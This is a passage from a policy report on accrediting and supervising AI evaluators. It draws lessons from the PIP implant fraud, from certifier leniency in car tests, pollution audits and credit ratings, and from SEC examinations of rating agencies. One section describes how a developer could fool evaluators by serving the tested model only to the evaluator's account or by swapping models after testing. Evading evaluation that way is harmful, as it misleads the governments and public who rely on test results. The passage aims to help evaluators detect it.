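The number of withdrawals can't separate these explanations, but other records could.

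| Explanation for few withdrawals | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Accredited bodies do good work | Independent repeat tests nearly always agree with the originals |
| They correct faults early | Many findings, quick proof of repair and few repeats |
| The accreditor protects its fees | Large clients escape sanctions for faults that cost small ones their accreditation |
| It wants to spare the body's clients | Deadlines slip most for bodies with many clients who need reports soon |
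| There are no replacements | Sanctions are rarest where only one or two bodies can do the test |

BRE's repeated findings are evidence against the second explanation in its case, and the disparity rates are evidence against the first for hospital accreditors. Neither proves that money was the reason. An accreditor may have too few staff, or its assessors may find it hard to be strict with colleagues they have known for years.

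With so few AI evaluators, the number of withdrawals would be even weaker evidence of how strict an accreditor is. Suppose an accreditor supervises 30 evaluators, and each has a 1% chance per year of deserving to lose its accreditation. The chance that none does in three years is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. In that case, a strict accreditor would have no withdrawals, the same as one that would never withdraw accreditation.

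The accreditor should publish how many visits it made, how many serious findings it recorded, how long corrections took, how many findings recurred and how often repeat tests disagreed. These totals needn't identify any evaluator, although with 30 evaluators some readers would guess. Publishing the reasons for a particular suspension is harder under present practice, but ISO/IEC 17011 permits an accreditor to release confidential information when the law requires it or a contract allows it. A government could make agreeing to such a contract a condition of recognition.

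## The PIP breast implants and the reform of notified bodies

For about ten years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland kept confirming that PIP's quality system complied with EU law. PIP had chosen TÜV as its notified body from the certifiers designated by EU member states, and needed TÜV's certificates to sell the implants across Europe. TÜV visited regularly and its paperwork was in order, so the case is a warning to anyone planning to supervise AI evaluators by reading their files.

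### What TÜV Rheinland examined

Directive 93/42, the law at the time, required a notified body to audit the manufacturer's quality system, examine the product's design file, and return periodically to check that the manufacturer still followed the approved system. PIP's design file specified a medical-grade gel from a supplier called NuSil.

Afssaps, then the French regulator of health products, lists 13 TÜV audits between October 1996 and January 2010 in its *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012). TÜV was satisfied with PIP's quality system at every audit after the first, which was a preliminary visit. Its last audit ended seven weeks before the inspection that uncovered the fraud.

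According to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Afssaps lists nine visits for those years.

### How PIP hid the gel

According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP's managers decided around 2000 to save money on silicone. The company kept its purchases of industrial gel off its books and falsified invoices so that it appeared to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. It filled implants with one gel or the other at random. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, said instead in March 2010 that PIP had always used its own gel in certain models and NuSil's in others. An employee told Afssaps that PIP had no written procedure for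 making its gel, so an auditor who read the company's procedures would have found no trace of the gel.

Afssaps missed the fraud too. Its inspectors visited PIP in June 2001 and found serious faults, including poor control of raw materials and a batch in which PIP had mixed the two components of NuSil's gel in the wrong proportions. They saw no gel other than NuSil's. PIP promised corrections, and that December Afssaps recorded every fault as resolved without going back to check. It didn't inspect the factory again for almost nine years.

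After the 2001 visit, Afssaps also asked PIP to send five implants for laboratory tests, which indicated that all five contained NuSil gel. Yet Afssaps' *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012) concludes that the vast majority of the gels PIP used while it was selling the implants did not comply. If three quarters of the implants had contained the wrong gel in 2001, five chosen at random would all have contained NuSil gel only about once in a thousand tries (0.25⁵). Perhaps PIP was using less industrial gel then, or the tests couldn't distinguish the gels. PIP may also have sent implants it knew would pass. A tester can prevent this by choosing the samples itself.

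The regulator and the certifier also reassured each other. In August 2001 Afssaps planned to suspend sales over a disinfectant PIP was using, then dropped the plan because the process matched PIP's certification file, a position TÜV supported. The day before, Australia's regulator had written to Afssaps that it suspected a problem with PIP's quality system. Afssaps' inspection unit later said it hadn't treated PIP as a priority partly because TÜV hadn't warned it of any problem. TÜV didn't send Afssaps its annual reports, and the directive didn't require it to.

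### How Afssaps found the fraud

Surgeons sent Afssaps 8 reports of problems with PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. The increase didn't make PIP stand out, because by the end of 2009 surgeons had reported ruptures in about 0.11% of the PIP silicone implants sold, compared with 0.12% for a rival brand. Surgeons disclosed many other ruptures only after the scandal became public. One surgeon emailed his concerns in November 2008, wrote again a year later and got an answer in March 2010.

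On 26 November 2009, an expert who advised Afssaps passed on a tip-off with photographs of containers of raw material that hadn't come from NuSil. Afssaps questioned PIP, found some of its answers inconsistent and sent an inspector. The inspection unit gave PIP five days' notice because it didn't yet suspect fraud, but the inspector received a photograph of the containers the day before the visit. He discovered the fraud on the second day of the visit, 17 March 2010. Afssaps suspended sales on 29 March, and TÜV withdrew all of PIP's certificates on 6 April.

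Because the fraud was so elaborate, Afssaps later saw no obvious reason to think that even an unannounced inspection in the intervening years would have exposed it. Afssaps had an interest in that conclusion, since it had made no such inspection. Still, an announced visit succeeded once the inspector had some idea what to look for, so the tip-off probably mattered more than surprise would have. Afssaps recommended combining more unannounced inspections with checks that the raw materials a company bought match the products it made. It also wanted inspectors to check what companies paid for those materials, since an unusually low price can indicate a poorer product.

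About 30,000 women in France had the implants when sales stopped, according to ANSM (2013), the agency that replaced Afssaps. Worldwide, hundreds of thousands of women had them. Experts found no evidence that the implants raised the risk of cancer. But the gel was irritating and its quality varied from batch to batch, so the French authorities advised surgeons to offer removal even to women without symptoms.

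### What the law expected of a certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the unapproved silicone from PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A district court dismissed her claim in 2013. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2014, holding that TÜV's work wasn't intended to protect patients and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required.

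In its 2017 judgment, known as *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The directive allowed them to do all of these and left them some discretion. But a notified body also had "a duty to be alert". If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could remain valid.

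This was probably the right reading of a directive which said that a notified body "may" pay unannounced visits. But it has a weakness as a general rule for supervision, because a certifier partly controls how much evidence it finds. An auditor who doesn't check the invoices won't find a suspicious one, and so may never have to act.

The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect patients, but it left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to national law.

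### How the national courts differed

The German Federal Court of Justice still dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In another PIP case in 2020, the court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages for neglecting its duties, and it sent that case back to a lower court.

A French court first ordered TÜV to pay damages. An appeal court reversed that decision, and its ruling would have forced some 1,700 women to repay their compensation. France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in October 2018 and ordered a retrial, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018).

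In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in a case brought by more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges thought TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants PIP had made. The court awarded each woman €3,000, or about €39 million in total. Three months later, an appeal court in Paris also found TÜV negligent, in a case brought by 2,700 women. TÜV says the real blame lies with PIP.

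The awards have since grown. In February 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, according to their lawyers, quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

The 2021 Aix ruling is hard to reconcile with *Schmitt* unless TÜV had already seen something that should have made it compare the quantities. Even then, the comparison might not have revealed the fraud if the quantities on the falsified invoices were consistent. TÜV would then have had to ask NuSil how much gel it had sold to PIP.

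### Who was checking the notified bodies

A notified body answered to the authority of the member state where it was based, so TÜV answered to the German authority and not to the French regulator responsible for PIP. Other countries had to accept its certificates. The whole EU market therefore depended on each national authority supervising its own certifiers properly.

In 2012, reporters for the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested the system by inventing a metal hip implant, based on a real one that its maker had recalled for safety reasons, and presenting it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. The EU had 78 at the time. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a press release about the investigation, accuses some notified bodies of caring more about attracting business than about protecting patients. *Manufacturers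 offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes how the reporters also travelled to Seoul to meet an organisation offering certification for the European market.

The investigation is good evidence of how some certifiers treated a prospective client, and it suggests that national authorities had been too lax with those certifiers. It couldn't measure how often notified bodies had approved real implants that were dangerous.

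Joint assessments began in 2013. Experts from the Commission and other member states visited a notified body together with its national authority, which made it harder for a country to protect a lenient certifier at home. That September, the European Commission's *Audits and assessments performed by notified bodies* (2013) set benchmarks for audits because notified bodies had been interpreting the same rules differently. It called for an unannounced audit of each manufacturer at least once every three years, but as a recommendation it was not legally binding.

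### What the 2017 Regulation changed

Regulation 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, made joint assessment a condition of designation. An applicant must meet the detailed requirements of Annex VII on organisation, independence, staff and procedures. A joint team visits the applicant before designation and later takes part in periodic full reassessments. Between reassessments, the national authority must audit each notified body on site at least once a year, twice as often as ISO/IEC 17011 requires of an accreditor. It must also observe the notified body's staff auditing manufacturers.

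The Regulation also changed what notified bodies must do at the factory. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each check would have affected PIP.

| Check | Directive 93/42 | Regulation 2017/745 | Likely effect on PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine audit | Periodic, usually yearly | At least once a year | None, since PIP passed them all |
| Unannounced audit | Allowed | At least every five years | Less time to hide barrels and labels |
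| Product tests | Allowed | Required on a sample at unannounced audits | Good chance of detection if the auditors chose the sample |
| Comparing materials bought with products made | Not required | Required where appropriate for the riskiest devices | Good chance of detection if the auditors also asked the supplier |

A surprise visit every five years is a modest requirement, and less than the Commission recommended in 2013. A company could run a fraud for four years before the first visit. The product tests and the comparison of quantities are probably more valuable, because they can reveal fraud that inspectors don't witness.

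### Queues and the proposal to loosen the rules

Existing notified bodies had to apply again under the stricter rules, and those that succeeded couldn't keep up with demand. The EU has extended the transition periods several times because of these bottlenecks, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. The extensions were meant to prevent product shortages, but they also let manufacturers keep selling devices with certificates issued under the old directive, so the lack of certifiers prolonged part of the system that had failed with PIP. A government that required every AI evaluator to be accredited from the first day could expect similar queues and pressure to postpone the deadline.

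On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Regulation. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025) lists proposed changes including more remote audits, less frequent surveillance audits and unannounced audits only "for-cause". Notified bodies could also have a structured dialogue with manufacturers, who had complained that these bodies couldn't advise them. The law firm calls these changes welcome for companies.

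The proposal was still in progress in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). That month, in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expected adoption by the summer. Manufacturers should check whether the EU has adopted the changes before relying on either the original or the proposed rules.

The Commission has a reasonable case for cutting some audits, since patients also suffer when a useful device leaves the market because its maker can't find a certifier. Limiting unannounced audits to cases with a specific cause is harder to defend. It would bring back the weakness in *Schmitt*, because certifiers would need evidence of a problem before making the unannounced visits most likely to uncover it. Surgeons' reports didn't clearly distinguish PIP from other manufacturers before 2010, and the photographs surfaced almost ten years after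 the fraud began. A cheaper compromise would be to keep a small number of random visits and concentrate them on the riskiest products.

### When the tested model isn't the deployed one

TÜV's audits couldn't reveal the substituted gel because they relied on documents that PIP controlled. An AI evaluator has the same problem when the developer changes a model after the test. An auditor who only reads the release records will miss the change if those records name the wrong version.

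The evaluator should therefore take its own samples. A developer that knows which account the evaluator uses could send that account's questions to the tested model, much as PIP could pick the implants it sent to Afssaps. Using ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify would be more like taking implants from a hospital's shelf.

Even then, a mixture is hard to detect. Suppose a developer sends one request in 20 to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one at busy times. An evaluator that makes 50 requests has about an 8% chance of never reaching the other model (0.95⁵⁰). If some requests do reach it, the evaluator still has to recognise two or three unusual answers when the main model's own answers vary anyway.

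Outside records could help, as NuSil's sales figures might have with PIP. When a developer rents computers from a cloud company, that company may be able to help confirm which version of the model was running. This would need the cloud company's cooperation and wouldn't work for a developer that runs the model on its own machines.

If an accreditor had compared TÜV's files with the directive, it might have found nothing missing, because the directive didn't require TÜV to test an implant or examine the invoices. The accreditor would also have had to ask whether the required checks could catch a manufacturer that lied. An accreditor of AI evaluators should similarly ask every evaluator how it knows that the model it tested is the one people use.

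## Whether competing certifiers become lenient

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid for its audits, so a stricter TÜV might have lost the contract to one of the EU's many other notified bodies. Economists hypothesize that when the inspected party picks and pays the inspector, inspectors win business by passing more clients, and each new rival makes them more lenient. If this is right, a government that licenses several AI evaluators and lets developers choose among them could make evaluation worse.

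### What would count as evidence

A high pass rate doesn't prove leniency. Suppose one garage passes 90% of the cars it tests and another passes 80%. The first may be lenient, or its customers may drive newer cars. Comparing pass rates can also hide leniency, because owners of bad cars look for an easy test. If a lenient garage attracts the worst cars and passes most of them, its pass rate may be no higher than a strict garage's.

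Researchers can get around this in several ways. They can have someone independent repeat the measurement, assign inspectors at random so that clients can't choose them, or wait to see whether the companies that passed later failed. They can also look at inspectors who have no customers to lose, since competition shouldn't affect them.

### Car tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages and dealers to test cars' emissions. It also fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage could win customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A loyal customer might bring in repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

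*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after accounting for the car's model, age and mileage and the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor meant a pass for about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

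Garages might cluster where people look after their cars, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby.

A difference in how the test treated older and newer cars provided stronger evidence of leniency. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that need about 50 miles of driving to recover. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on later models, so faults were easier to hide this way on older cars. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a difference that is hard to explain by better maintenance.

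New garages responded to competition much more strongly than established ones did, although new garages with no competitor nearby were stricter than average. New garages needed customers quickly, since 40% of them stopped testing within a year.

The study's evidence of cheating comes from these patterns, without direct observation of cheating at any garage. It is still good evidence for the hypothesis, and it also suggests that routine supervision isn't enough to remove the effect. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every facility. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

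### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Under the normal system, the factory hires and pays a private auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can disqualify dishonest ones, and no audit firm may serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

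In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly moved about half of the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements in both groups.

Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. For one air pollutant, they reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, and some auditors had probably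 not taken the measurements.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

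False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on better firms joining. The factories responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the trial can't establish how much each part contributed. There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts.

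| Change | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | None |
| Repeat measurements | Tentative: after a recent recheck, auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system |
| Pay for accuracy | Fairly good: reported pollution jumped when it began, though the researchers didn't randomise the timing |

Duflo and colleagues expected some parts of the reform to fail on their own. For example, factories could still shop for a favourable auditor if a central fund paid auditors but nobody assigned them, and could still bribe an auditor if pay rose without rechecks. The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI would copy the central fund and the assignment of auditors, but it would also need repeat tests before anyone could expect results like Gujarat's.

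The trial tests the part of the hypothesis about who picks and pays the auditors better than any of the other studies, but it didn't vary the number of auditors competing for work. It also weakens the case for relying on rotation, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were making up results.

New York fixed the price, and garages competed on leniency. In Gujarat, prices were unregulated and fell below the cost of honest work. A minimum fee for AI evaluations might therefore stop evaluators from doing inadequate work to save money, but it wouldn't stop them from competing on leniency.

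### Bond ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the American market until Fitch, a much smaller agency, began to expand. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare industries in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011).

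Where Fitch gained more market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time, the figure fell to one in nine and was only weakly significant.

Higher ratings could mean that companies had become safer, so the results on defaults are more informative. They show that ratings were worse at separating bad borrowers from good ones when there was more competition. With little competition, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as sound. That ratio fell to 2.2 with more competition.

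Issuers couldn't have caused this simply by dropping the stricter agency, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth with different controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Because of this conflicting finding, the bond study supports the hypothesis less strongly than the car tests do.

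### Inspecting factories for global brands

Clothing brands and other multinationals hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

Audit teams also reported fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. One large auditing company carried out all the audits, so competition between companies can't explain these differences. An accreditor that approves an evaluator as a whole could miss similar differences between its teams.

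An auditor who reports few problems isn't necessarily lenient. Suppliers that volunteer to pay for audits may run better factories, for example. But Short and colleagues had reason to expect a returning auditor to miss more problems than a new one, because people tend to look where they found problems last time and may grow friendly with the managers.

This is a reason to add a newcomer to each team of embedded AI evaluators. Replacing the whole team would be slow, because every new member would need time to understand the developer's systems. The result on all-male teams is harder to apply to AI, since the auditors were judging workplaces and often had to notice how managers treated workers. It isn't evidence that a mixed team would get a model to score higher on a hacking test.

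### When competition makes certifiers stricter

Competition doesn't always lower standards. A.M. Best was once the only agency rating American insurance companies. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that the ratings became more informative after S&P entered the market. S&P was stricter than A.M. Best, which can attract business. An insurer that is sounder than others with the same A.M. Best grade has a reason to pay for a tougher second rating, provided its customers know that S&P is stricter.

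Becker and Milbourn also mention a study by Hong and Kacperczyk that found benefits from competition among analysts who recommend shares. Large investors use these recommendations and pay for them indirectly. They also learn fairly soon whether an analyst was right, whereas a corporate bond may not mature until 10 or 20 years after its first rating.

Buyers of factory goods have a similar interest in strict inspection, because they suffer when it fails. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. After a building collapse in Bangladesh killed 1,100 people, the public blamed the global retailers that bought from the factories inside, and many agreed to pay for safety improvements. This pressure may explain why auditors found more violations when buyers paid for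 the audits, though that result doesn't show that buyers dismiss lenient auditors.

The cases differ mainly in who wants an accurate answer and how soon anyone can tell that an answer was wrong.

| Market | Who pays the certifier | Who needs an accurate answer | When errors show | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car tests | The driver | The state | Rarely | More lenient |
| Corporate bonds | The borrower | Investors | After years | More lenient, but disputed |
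| Insurers' ratings | The insurer | The insurer's customers, and sound insurers | After years | A stricter entrant |
| Share analysts | Investors, indirectly | Investors | Often within months | Beneficial |
| Frontier AI tests | The developer, donors or nobody | Governments, customers and the public | From days to never | Unknown |

A certifier also needs something to lose if it is caught being lenient. Suppose the largest contract held by Calder, the hypothetical nonprofit evaluator, brings in $1.8 million a year after subtracting the costs Calder would avoid without the contract. If a harsh report would add 20 percentage points to the chance of losing that contract, leniency is worth an average of $360,000 a year. If a lenient report has a 2% chance of coming to light, and exposure would cost Calder $10 million in future work, the average cost of leniency is $200,000. A director who cared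 only about money would therefore choose the lenient report. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the average cost would be $1 million, and the same director would report honestly.

A rival evaluator could change both what Calder gains from leniency and what it loses if the leniency is exposed. If the developer could switch to the rival, a harsh report might raise Calder's chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, which would make leniency worth $720,000. Calder would also share future work with the rival, so it would have less than $10 million at stake. But if governments or insurers chose evaluators by their record, they could switch to the rival too, and exposure would cost Calder more.

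### What applies to frontier AI

Frontier AI evaluation has several of the conditions that go with leniency. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and doesn't rely on the published report the way an investor relies on a rating. An evaluator that underestimates the risk of a biological attack may never be proved wrong. The developer can also decide to have no outside evaluation, an option New York's drivers didn't have, so even an evaluator without rivals has a reason to be lenient.

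Having few evaluators offers little protection, since the first competing garage had the largest effect on leniency in New York. Having few clients makes the problem worse, because an evaluator that fails one might lose nearly half its income, while a garage that fails a car loses one customer among many. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

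Charitable funding helps with evaluators' income but doesn't remove the competition between them. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI but still needs OpenAI to give it access. Like New York's garages, evaluators that charge nothing can't undercut one another on price, so they might compete by accepting shorter visits or looser rules on redaction. Nonprofits can also behave badly under competition. Bennett and colleagues describe research by Snyder showing that when nonprofit liver-transplant centres had more competitors, they exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list.

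Some errors in AI evaluation come to light quickly. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are strong and hobbyists defeat them a few days after release, the mistake is public. Concern for reputation should therefore discourage leniency more in tests of safeguards than in forecasts of rare disasters. It would discourage leniency more if evaluators had to publish specific claims that outsiders could later check.

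New commercial evaluators may turn out lenient, like New York's new garages, or strict, like S&P in insurance. The outcome probably depends on who reads their reports. A consultancy such as Accenture has a reputation in other work to protect, which a new garage doesn't. But a developer will pay extra for a tougher evaluation only if its customers, insurers or regulators treat that evaluation differently from an easy one, and they currently have little information to help them tell the two apart.

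The sizes of these effects don't transfer to AI, so nobody should expect each new evaluator to raise pass rates by 0.07 percentage points, or a pooled fund to cut false reports by 80%. The effect would also be hard to measure in AI, because frontier evaluators produce at most a few dozen comparable reports a year, whereas Bennett and colleagues had millions of tests. An accreditor will therefore have to look for leniency in individual cases, by repeating tests.

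Paying AI evaluators for accuracy, as Gujarat paid its pollution auditors, would need particular care. Gujarat's auditors and the engineers who checked their readings measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so a large gap between them was a good sign that the auditor was wrong. But if an AI evaluator finds a dangerous ability that a second evaluator misses, the first may be right. A bonus for matching the second result would reward evaluators for using the same weak methods as everyone else. It would be safer to pay them a fixed fee and have a third team investigate large disagreements.

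Assignment by an outside body looks more promising. California's November report suggested considering it, and the Gujarat trial is the best evidence in its favour, though the trial can't isolate the effect of assignment. The random draw in Gujarat included dozens of audit firms. If only two AI evaluators can test properly for biological risks, a random draw adds little, and the developer will know both well. Outside assignment would still stop the developer from dropping one after a harsh report.

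### Shopping for an accreditor

Evaluators can also shop around for an accreditor. In the United States, an evaluator that received a list of serious faults from ANAB could apply to A2LA instead. An accreditor that wants the fee has the same reason to be lenient as a garage. The studies above looked at inspectors and certifiers, so applying their findings to accreditors is an inference. But conditions seem to favour leniency, because few readers of a test report know which body accredited the evaluator, let alone how strict it is.

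The EU's ban on competition between national accreditation bodies removes the temptation to be lenient with applicants who might leave. But a monopoly can be lenient for other reasons, as the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found with UKAS, Britain's only national accreditation body. It can also be slow, and applicants then can't switch to a faster one.

Where several accreditors compete, a regulator that relies on them could make it less useful for evaluators to shop for a lenient one. It could require every evaluator to declare earlier applications, refusals and unresolved findings, and let the new accreditor see the old one's file. It could refuse to recognise a move to another accreditor while a serious finding remains open. It could arrange repeat tests on a sample of evaluators from each accreditor and publish how often the results disagreed. Leniency would then hurt an accreditor whose evaluators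 often failed those tests.

A single accreditor for frontier AI would be simpler at first, since there may be only a few dozen applicants and too few expert assessors to staff two competing programmes. The regulator would then need to check the accreditor's work itself, because no rival would have a reason to expose the accreditor's mistakes.

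## How regulators examine credit rating agencies

Regulators already check the work of credit rating agencies directly. Like AI evaluators, these agencies give opinions about rare future events, choose their own methods, and are usually picked and paid by the company they rate.

### Why official recognition didn't prevent the 2008 failures

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous, and a few banks supplied much of the work. The agencies also had little data on what would happen if house prices fell nationwide. Official recognition made the agencies' mistakes more harmful. American regulators had built ratings into their rules since the 1930s, so many investors had to choose highly rated securities to comply, whether or not they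 trusted the ratings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised certain agencies but did not examine them regularly. It began registering them under a new law only in 2007, after banks had sold most of the bad securities.

The official inquiry into the financial crisis called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", as quoted by Egan-Jones (2026), a small rival of the largest agencies. At Moody's, for example, after the agency found an error in a model behind some of its ratings, a committee in Europe voted to leave those ratings unchanged, partly to protect the firm's reputation, according to A-Team Insight.

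### What SEC examiners read

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC and required it to examine every registered agency each year. The examiners must cover eight areas: whether the agency follows its own procedures and rating methods, how it manages conflicts of interest, its ethics policies, its internal supervision, its governance, the work of its compliance officer, its handling of complaints, and its rules on the jobs that former staff take.

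In the process described in SEC (2025), examiners pick a sample of rating decisions, favouring large or active markets and cases where a mistake would hurt many investors. They read the files behind those decisions, including model outputs and committee records, and interview analysts. They also review agency staff's shareholdings, look into tips from outsiders, and check whether the agency has fixed the faults they found earlier. They send each agency a letter with findings and recommendations, and can refer serious matters to the SEC's enforcement division.

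A sample can cover only a tiny part of a large agency's work. S&P had about 1,056,000 ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, so an examiner who read 1,000 of its files would see fewer than one in a thousand.

The law also forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so examiners can check whether an agency followed its method but not whether the method is good. The SEC staff therefore warn that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves.

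### What they found

The SEC published its newest staff report in April 2026, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. The previous one, from January 2025, lists 25 apparent breaches at eight of the ten registered agencies. The staff considered three of them serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of ratings:

- At a large agency, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency convened a new committee and eventually dismissed the analyst.
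- A medium-sized agency failed for about five years to apply every relevant method to one client, although several committees had reviewed the rating in that time.
- At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and an unscheduled committee soon met to take it. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings, but sent the employee a warning letter.

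The first two agencies say they found and reported the faults themselves. The examinations are still useful, because a firm that expects examiners every year has more reason to look for faults and admit them. But in the second case, the SEC had presumably examined the agency several times while the mistake continued, and the person who noticed it was the chair of a rating committee.

Most of the other findings concern procedure. For example, directors used personal email for confidential business, and agencies published incomplete rating histories. One small agency gave examiners a newly written summary instead of the original model records they had asked for.

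Examiners found similar faults more than a decade earlier. According to Carrier Management (2013), they found that all the large agencies and six smaller ones kept inadequate records of rating actions, and that six agencies hadn't followed their own methods. The SEC staff report that agencies fix most of the faults they are told about, but some don't. One small agency received a recommendation in 2022 about checking its information. The staff told it in 2023 that its first attempt to address the recommendation was inadequate, and it still hadn't properly addressed it when the 2024 examinations ended.

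### What readers can't learn from the findings

The staff report doesn't name the registered agencies, officially called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). It uses labels such as "Large NRSRO #1" and "Small NRSRO #2", and lists the agencies in random order within each size group. An investor can learn that an analyst at Moody's, S&P or Fitch voted on a rating despite a prohibited conflict, but not which of the three employed the analyst. The random order also makes it hard to follow one agency's record from year to year. The two agencies without findings get no public credit because they aren't named either.

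An agency's name becomes public when the SEC brings a formal case. The SEC's *Current NRSROs* lists such orders beside each agency's registration documents.

Anonymity matters less where clients can't easily switch agencies. The three large agencies held 94.15% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007. Excluding government bonds, they still held about 79%. If the SEC revoked S&P's registration, half of all ratings would lose their official status, so the threat of revocation isn't very credible.

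### How insurance regulators came to rely on registration

American insurers must hold more capital against riskier investments. State insurance regulators, working through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), usually take an investment's risk category directly from its credit rating. In 2024 they did this for more than 152,000 securities, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026). The NAIC accepts any agency that the SEC has registered.

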